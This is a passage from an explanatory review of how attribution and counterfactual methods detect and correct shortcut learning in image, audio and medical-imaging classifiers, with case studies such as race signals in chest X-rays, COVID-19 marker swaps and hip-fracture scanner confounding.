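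For their next test, they planted a cue by adding low-pitched noise to every spoken "zero" in a collection of recorded digits, then trained a network on the result. It classified 98% of recordings with this noise as "zero", whatever the digit, so it relied on the noise. Its relevance over time looked much like a normal network's, except that it also covered the silence before and after the word. Its relevance over frequency was concentrated below 50 Hz, while the normal network's followed the pitch of the voice.

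This is a clear success at confirming a planted frequency cue, but the published example compares the normal network on a clean recording with the shortcut network on a noisy one. As with the watermarks, the explanation might also assign relevance to the noise when the network ignores it. Running the normal network on the noisy recording would test for this.

The method may also have found a flaw that nobody had planted. In a network that classifies heart recordings, frequency zero, which is the average level of the signal, had the most relevance for 44% of heartbeats in a test set. Cardiologists look at the shape and timing of the peaks instead. This may be a real shortcut, but the relevance of a frequency is proportional to its strength, so the average level could rank first just because it is the strongest part of a recording. A direct test would be to add a small constant to each recording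 and check whether the diagnosis changes.

*Time series saliency maps* (2025) applies Integrated Gradients to frequencies and checks the result against two filters whose response is known. *FreqRISE* (2024) masks frequencies and records the effect. Removing the 10% of frequencies that it ranked highest in spoken digits lowered the average probability of the right answer to 0.25.

In *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adjust an input to reduce the network's error, then measure how well each frequency of the adjusted version matches the original. In artificial data with one known signal per class, the method identified the right signal more than 90% of the time, even with strong noise. They argue that frequencies are easier to delete cleanly than pixels, because a frequency with zero strength is absent, whereas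 a pixel set to zero is still visible as black. That is mathematically correct, but a photograph without some of its frequencies can still look unlike anything in the training data.

Liu and colleagues scored methods on a set of small photographs by how well they separated important from unimportant parts of the input. With ResNet-18, their method scored 6.59, and Integrated Gradients on pixels scored 2.62. A simple baseline that ranked frequencies by their strength in the picture, without using the network, scored nearly as high as their method, at 6.34. Much of the advantage over pixel methods may therefore come from the way photographs concentrate their content in a few frequencies, and a frequency map, like a heat map, can mostly reflect the picture rather than the network.

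### The frequencies of a heat map

A seemingly simpler method is to take the Fourier transform of an ordinary heat map. Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024) did this for over 150 models in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* and found that more accurate models had heat maps with less high-frequency content. They interpret this as greater reliance on low frequencies.

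The frequency spectrum of a saliency map depends partly on the method that produced the map. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) compared several methods on one network and found much more high-frequency content in maps from gradient-based methods than in maps from methods that alter the input.

Many heat maps also discard signs, which can move a peak to the wrong frequency. In the eight-pixel example, the absolute weights are $(1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0)$. Their transform is non-zero at $k=0$ and $k=4$ but zero at $k=2$, the frequency the model detects.

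### Wavelets: scale and place together

A wavelet is a short wave that fades out on both sides. Stretching or shrinking it matches coarser or finer detail, and moving it matches different places, so a wavelet transform records both scale and location. In *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision*, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023) mask parts of an image's wavelet transform, rebuild the image and measure how the network's output varies. For a photograph of a fox, the resulting map separated the fine fur inside the ear from the ear's outline.

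They also checked how well the importance scores predicted the drop in the network's confidence from removing parts of the input. For ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.11 for Integrated Gradients. When they collapsed the scales into an ordinary heat map, the correlation fell to −0.04, so the scale information accounted for the improvement, although even 0.19 is low.

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, use gradients instead, which is faster. If $z$ is the wavelet transform of a picture and $\mathcal{W}^{-1}$ turns it back into pixels, the importance of each coefficient is

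$$\left|\frac{\partial f(\mathcal{W}^{-1}(z))}{\partial z}\right|$$

Adding up the importance at each scale gives a profile of the frequencies a model uses. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks relied more on coarse scales than ordinary networks did, which agrees with earlier studies that filtered the images.

That agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a test with a planted cue. The main experiments in both wavelet papers measure what happens when parts of the input are removed or restored. They don't include a model that must rely on a known frequency band, so they can't show how often a wavelet map would reveal that reliance.

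### Would a person recognise a fault?

A frequency map of a photograph is a square of bright dots, with low frequencies near the centre and high ones near the edge. Few people could tell from the dots that a network relies on stripes. It is more helpful to turn the selected frequencies back into a picture. When Wang and colleagues ran their 2025 search five times on pictures of aeroplanes, it selected different frequencies, but the filtered pictures all had similar strips. Someone who compared only the frequency maps might have thought the runs had found different cues.

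Even when an explanation shows the cue clearly, people may not recognize it as a fault. Zebras have stripes, for example, so a network that identifies them by their stripes will usually be right. Using stripes causes problems only when the image shows a horse, a cartoon or a striped shirt.

People have a better chance of recognizing a frequency shortcut when the frequencies have a known meaning. Men's voices have a basic pitch of at least about 85 Hz, so a speech classifier that depends on sound below 50 Hz is suspicious. In aerial photographs, scales correspond to sizes on the ground. *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes a solar panel detector that responded to a panel at three scales but to a swimming pool at only one. An expert who knows how large panels are could use this to judge what the detector had mistaken for one.

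Researchers interpreted these examples themselves. In user studies of heat maps, people tried to pick out a faulty model, but the main experiments behind these tools include no such test with frequency maps. Vielhaben and colleagues cite a finding that, for signals over time, users preferred seeing similar training examples to seeing relevance scores drawn over the input. A fair test would give people maps from models with and without a planted frequency cue, and would include inputs that contain the cue even though the model ignores it.

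Researchers who study detectors of AI-generated pictures mostly test frequencies directly. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) examines a network that identifies which generator made a picture. The network's accuracy held up without low frequencies but collapsed without high ones. The researchers then transplanted the fine detail of generated pictures into real photographs and plain grey fields. The network still responded to this detail, though more weakly, when they scrambled its arrangement, so most of the signal didn't depend on location. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2026) also swapped frequencies between real and generated pictures, but found that its detectors depended mainly on low frequencies.

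Detectors of AI-generated images can legitimately use faint traces of the generator as evidence, but relying on traces of JPEG compression is a shortcut. Both kinds of trace can lie in the fine detail, so a map that marks high frequencies may look the same whichever one the detector uses. Changing the compression, as Grommelt and colleagues did with their GenImage detector, can show which one it is.

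## X-ray classifiers that use signals radiologists cannot see

Most radiologists assume that an X-ray doesn't show a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues found that ordinary networks can recognise it (*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, 2022). They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays. The AUROC for Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99, and it was above 0.95 on X-rays from a different collection. Other networks recognised race from chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck.

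The study treats race as a social category, not a biological one, so it isn't obvious what the networks detect. The signal might come from anatomy, from diseases more common in one group, or from how hospitals take the X-rays.

### Testing the explanations one by one

Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from each suspected factor alone. They also removed some factors or held them constant, then retested the networks.

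| Possible explanation | Test | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body shape | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Body shape | Network, within groups of similar body-mass index | 0.92–0.99 |
| Disease | Diagnoses alone, two collections | 0.61, 0.57 |
| Disease | Network, X-rays with no disease finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Disease | Network trained on data with an equal mix of diseases | 0.75 |
| Bone density | Network, after clipping the brightest pixels, two collections | 0.96, 0.94 |
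| Several factors | Age, sex, disease and body shape together | 0.64–0.65 |

On mammograms, breast density alone scored 0.54, and density with age scored 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the network.

No recorded factor, alone or combined with others, came close to the networks' performance. According to the abstract, proxies for race don't explain the result, but the 0.75 for an equal mix of diseases fits this conclusion poorly. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the drop may only reflect a smaller training set. Training on a random set of the same size would test this.

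The bone test is also limited because the researchers had no way to check how much bone remained visible after clipping. Clipping hides differences in density by making everything above a certain brightness look the same.

### A signal in every part of the picture

Gichoya and colleagues next tried to locate the signal. They divided X-rays into a 3×3 grid and removed one square at a time, which made little difference to performance. In most cases, a network could do almost as well with a single square as with the whole picture, so removing one square couldn't show which squares the network had been using.

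Heat maps didn't help identify the signal. Covering the regions they highlighted lowered the AUROC, but it stayed at 0.67 or higher. No region was consistently important, so even an accurate map would have had no particular place to mark. The researchers call these experiments "non-contributory".

Filtering by frequency gave a similar result. Networks trained on images without low frequencies still recognised race when the radiologists could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. Networks trained on blurred images also did well until the blur was severe, and even 4×4-pixel images gave better results than chance. Because the researchers trained networks on the filtered images, these tests show that many frequencies contain the signal, but not which ones a network uses when all of them are present.

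Later work has found more possible sources of the signal. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites an experiment in which Burns and colleagues identified race from brightness histograms, which count the pixels at each brightness and contain no anatomy. It also cites evidence that the position in which the X-ray was taken contributes substantially. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes in words how sets of X-rays differ, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race prediction from heart ultrasound transferred poorly between hospitals and seemed to depend on known confounders.

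Gichoya and colleagues found that their networks worked at other hospitals and when trained on images from a single type of equipment, which is evidence against a purely technical explanation. But many hospitals could share a habit, such as X-raying certain patients lying down, so the question is still open.

### Does a diagnostic network use the signal?

The networks in these experiments learned to identify race because the researchers trained them to. A network trained to detect pneumonia might ignore the same signal. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes, but their experiments didn't test this. They inferred it by combining their finding with earlier reports that diagnostic networks make different errors for different groups.

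One common test freezes a diagnostic network and trains a new output layer to predict race from the network's internal activity. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found information about age, race and sex in networks for chest X-rays, eye images and skin images. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a general-purpose X-ray model with three experienced radiologists on 480 images, and found more demographic information in the model's internal activity than the radiologists could see.

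A network can encode information without using it, so a useful control is a network never trained to diagnose disease. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods*, networks trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs. Diagnostic training therefore added little to the encoding of race, which suggests that these networks learned race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all.

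Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, combined several approaches to this problem, including resampling the test patients and training networks on several tasks at once. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* goes further by checking whether networks that encode an attribute more strongly also treat groups less equally. If changing the encoding doesn't change the inequality, the shortcut is probably not the cause, and the study found such cases.

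Whether a failure shows up also depends on the performance measure. Suppose a network gives every patient in one group a score 0.1 higher than it otherwise would. The ranking of patients within that group stays the same, so the group's AUROC does too. But if doctors act on scores above 0.5, a healthy patient whose score rises from 0.45 to 0.55 becomes a false alarm.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) audited 299 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. None had a significant race difference in AUROC at either hospital. At a shared threshold, however, false-positive rates differed significantly by race in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other. Pretraining on racially balanced data didn't remove this difference. The median difference was 0.096 with balanced data and 0.089 with ordinary data.

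A difference in false alarms doesn't prove that a model uses race, because the groups may also differ in age or other illnesses. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* cites evidence that gaps in missed diagnoses tend to disappear after researchers control for such factors. In the 2026 audit, comparing patients within finer subgroups left the gap significant in 71 to 83 of the 91 models in that analysis.

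The most direct test would be to change only the race signal in an X-ray and see whether the diagnosis changes. Nobody can do this cleanly without knowing what the signal is. For the same reason, a user of TextCAVs would have no phrase to test.

### Swapping markers on COVID-19 X-rays

The COVID-19 detectors that DeGrave and colleagues studied relied partly on cues that people could see and edit. To copy a common dataset design, the researchers took 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital system and 408 positive ones from scientific publications and websites, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the disease.

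Poor results on outside data raised the suspicion of a shortcut, and each later step narrowed down the cause.

| Step | Result | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| Test on X-rays from other hospitals | The networks lost half of their predictive performance | Something they had learned didn't transfer |
| Try simpler networks and stricter disease labels | The drop remained | Neither network size nor those labels explained it |
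| Look at heat maps | They highlighted side markers, picture edges and shoulders, as well as lungs | These were cues worth testing |
| Redraw X-rays as the opposite class | Lungs, markers and borders changed, and the classifiers' answers usually switched | The altered features included most of what the classifiers used |
| Swap markers and move shoulders | The predicted odds of COVID-19 changed sharply | The classifiers responded to these cues |

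Unlike the redrawn pictures, which changed many features at once, the manual edits could show which feature had switched the answer. In one pair of X-rays, giving the negative picture the marker from the positive one raised the classifier's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. The reverse swap lowered the log odds by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280.

The researchers compared each change with the effects of 1,000 random swaps. If $r$ of $n$ random swaps have a larger effect than the marker, the estimated probability of such an effect by chance is

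$$p = \frac{r+1}{n+1}$$

For the negative picture, only four of the 1,000 random swaps raised the odds more ($p = 0.005$), and for the positive picture, none lowered them more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to appear in positive X-rays, raised the log odds by 6.57.

The outside test had already revealed a problem, and the heat maps were useful because they suggested specific edits. But the test could miss shortcuts that still worked at the new hospitals, such as a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam.

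*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* instead looks for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic network. Its "detectives" are networks that can respond only to a particular property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays, a diagnostic network could use that property as a shortcut. The method found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals assembled. It can detect differences that people can't see, but only in properties that someone has thought to test.

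### Hip fractures and the scanner

Hospital records can help when nobody knows how to edit a cue. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained models on 17,587 hip X-rays. The models identified the scanner with an AUROC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. Hospital information such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order predicted fractures better than the X-rays did, with an AUROC of 0.89.

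To test whether the fracture model used such information, the researchers changed which patients were in the test set. They paired each X-ray with a fracture with one without a fracture from a similar patient, and made the matching stricter in stages.

| Patients matched on | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
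| All of these, plus scanner and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than chance. Its apparent skill had come from features correlated with fractures, which matching only on age and sex would have missed. This is strong evidence that the model used those features, whereas the perfect score for recognising scanners is not strong evidence that it used scanner identity. The two are easy to confuse. *SHORTKIT-ML*, for example, describes scanner identity as predicting fracture labels "with perfect accuracy", but the perfect score was for identifying the scanner.

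The model's design probably made it worse at finding fractures. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299×299 pixels, ran it through a network trained on everyday photographs and kept only ten summary numbers, most of which varied mainly with the scanner. They also tested a network by Gale and colleagues that zoomed in on the hip joint at higher resolution. Its AUROC was 0.99 before and after matching. The hospital in that test had recorded fewer variables, so the matching was less strict, but the result shows that a network can score well without relying on the scanner.

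### Beer, refried beans and knees

In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. A knee X-ray can't plausibly show either habit. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes the results to differences such as X-ray equipment and clinic markers. Eating habits vary by region, so a network that recognises the clinic could do better than chance.

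The absurdity of the question exposed the shortcut. If the researchers had predicted future knee pain with an AUROC of 0.73, readers might have accepted the result as a medical discovery, and the networks' heat maps might not have revealed the mistake to them. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* notes that the predictions about beans also came with heat maps, which it calls spurious.

### Recent audits

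Auditors now often test medical networks by altering the images. *Mask of Truth*, published in 2025, hides parts of an image and measures how well a network still performs. This gave strong evidence of shortcuts on chest X-rays, but the scores showed no sign of them on photographs of the eye. According to the study, an explanation can mark the correct part of the eye even if the network uses the wrong feature there.

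*RoentMod*, from 2026, edits a normal chest X-ray to add one disease. Existing diagnostic models often raised their scores for other diseases too. The models could have learned to link diseases that occur together in hospital data, but some diseases also look alike, and the editing program might add signs of more than one.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* reviewed papers from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report them.

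### Which explanations find a planted cue?

*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) tested explanation tools on networks that detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. The researchers added one of three cues (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted dark area) to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive X-rays. The test set had the same cue in the same proportion, so accuracy rose as the cue became more common and did not reveal any reliance on it.

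Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, takes the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution and asks how much of the cue they cover:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{cue pixels among the top 10\%}}{\text{all cue pixels}}$$

If a tag has 500 pixels and 400 of them are in the top 10%, the score is 0.8. A random map would score about 0.1. The other measure is the correlation between the explanations of the same X-ray with and without the cue, which should be low if the cue changes the diagnosis.

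The researchers compared Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates counterfactual X-rays. They also tested Attri-Net, a network that draws a map for each disease and bases its diagnosis on the maps. Attri-Net had the best overall balance, and SHAP was the best of the tools for ordinary networks. SHAP did extremely well on tags but was weaker on the bright lines, probably because it hides patches of the image and a patch can easily cover a small tag. Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM did poorly. Guided Backprop's sensitivity was similar whether or not the training data contained the cue.

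Sun and colleagues tested only three visible, localised cues and had no human participants, which is too little to support their conclusion that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour. SHAP also outperformed the other methods in Zhou and colleagues' bird experiments, where it again did best on watermarks, so its advantage may be limited to cues of that kind.

The comparison with unaffected networks also has a flaw. Both measures include only X-rays whose diagnosis switches when the researchers add the cue. If the diagnosis switches in a network trained without the cue, the cue has still affected the output, so a map that marks the cue is correct, but Sun and colleagues would count it as a false alarm.

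A later study, *Attri-Net* (2024), tried to correct the network as well. Attri-Net's general explanation for an enlarged heart had a confounder sensitivity of 0.747 for the planted tag. After the researchers added guidance about which regions to use, the sensitivity fell to 0.002. They could give this guidance because they knew where the tag was.

### Correcting a network after the discovery

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on scarce data. Four of them need group labels, which record both a picture's class and whether it contains the cue.

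| Method | What it does | Needs group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Trains for the best result on the worst-performing group | Yes |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on a small, balanced set | Yes |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from the network's internal activity | Yes |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction during training | Yes |
| CFKD | Adds counterfactual pictures to the training data | No |

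CFKD improved performance most consistently. Bender helped to develop it, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

P-ClArC shows why correction can do harm. If $v$ is the cue's direction, with length 1, and $z$ is the average activity for pictures without the cue, the method changes a picture's activity $a$ to

$$a' = a - v(v^\top a) + v(v^\top z)$$

Suppose $a = (3, 2)$, $v = (1, 0)$ and $z = (0.5, 1.8)$, where $z$ is the average for clean pictures. Replacing the part of $a$ along $v$ with the same part of $z$ gives $(0.5, 2)$, so only the first number changes. If that number also contained evidence of disease, this change removes it.

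Scarce data also make it hard to choose between corrected networks. If a hospital sets aside 100 X-rays for validation and a tag matches the diagnosis in 98 of them, only the other two can be used to test whether a network still follows the tag. One lucky answer then raises the measured accuracy on those two from 50% to 100%. Delzer and Bender found that this shortage made model selection unreliable.

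A hospital can use a label-based method even if nobody can see the cue, because it can take group labels, such as the scanner or the patient's recorded race, from its files. CFKD doesn't need group labels, but its altered pictures need correct class labels, and the program that alters the pictures has to be able to change the cue without changing the disease. Changing only the cue is easier when it is a tag than when it is a signal spread over the whole X-ray.

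A network that can no longer use one irrelevant cue may learn another. When Hill and colleagues stopped their knee networks from using one such cue, the networks learned others that they had not used before, including the year of the X-ray. Developers therefore need to test a corrected network for other cues as well as the one they removed.
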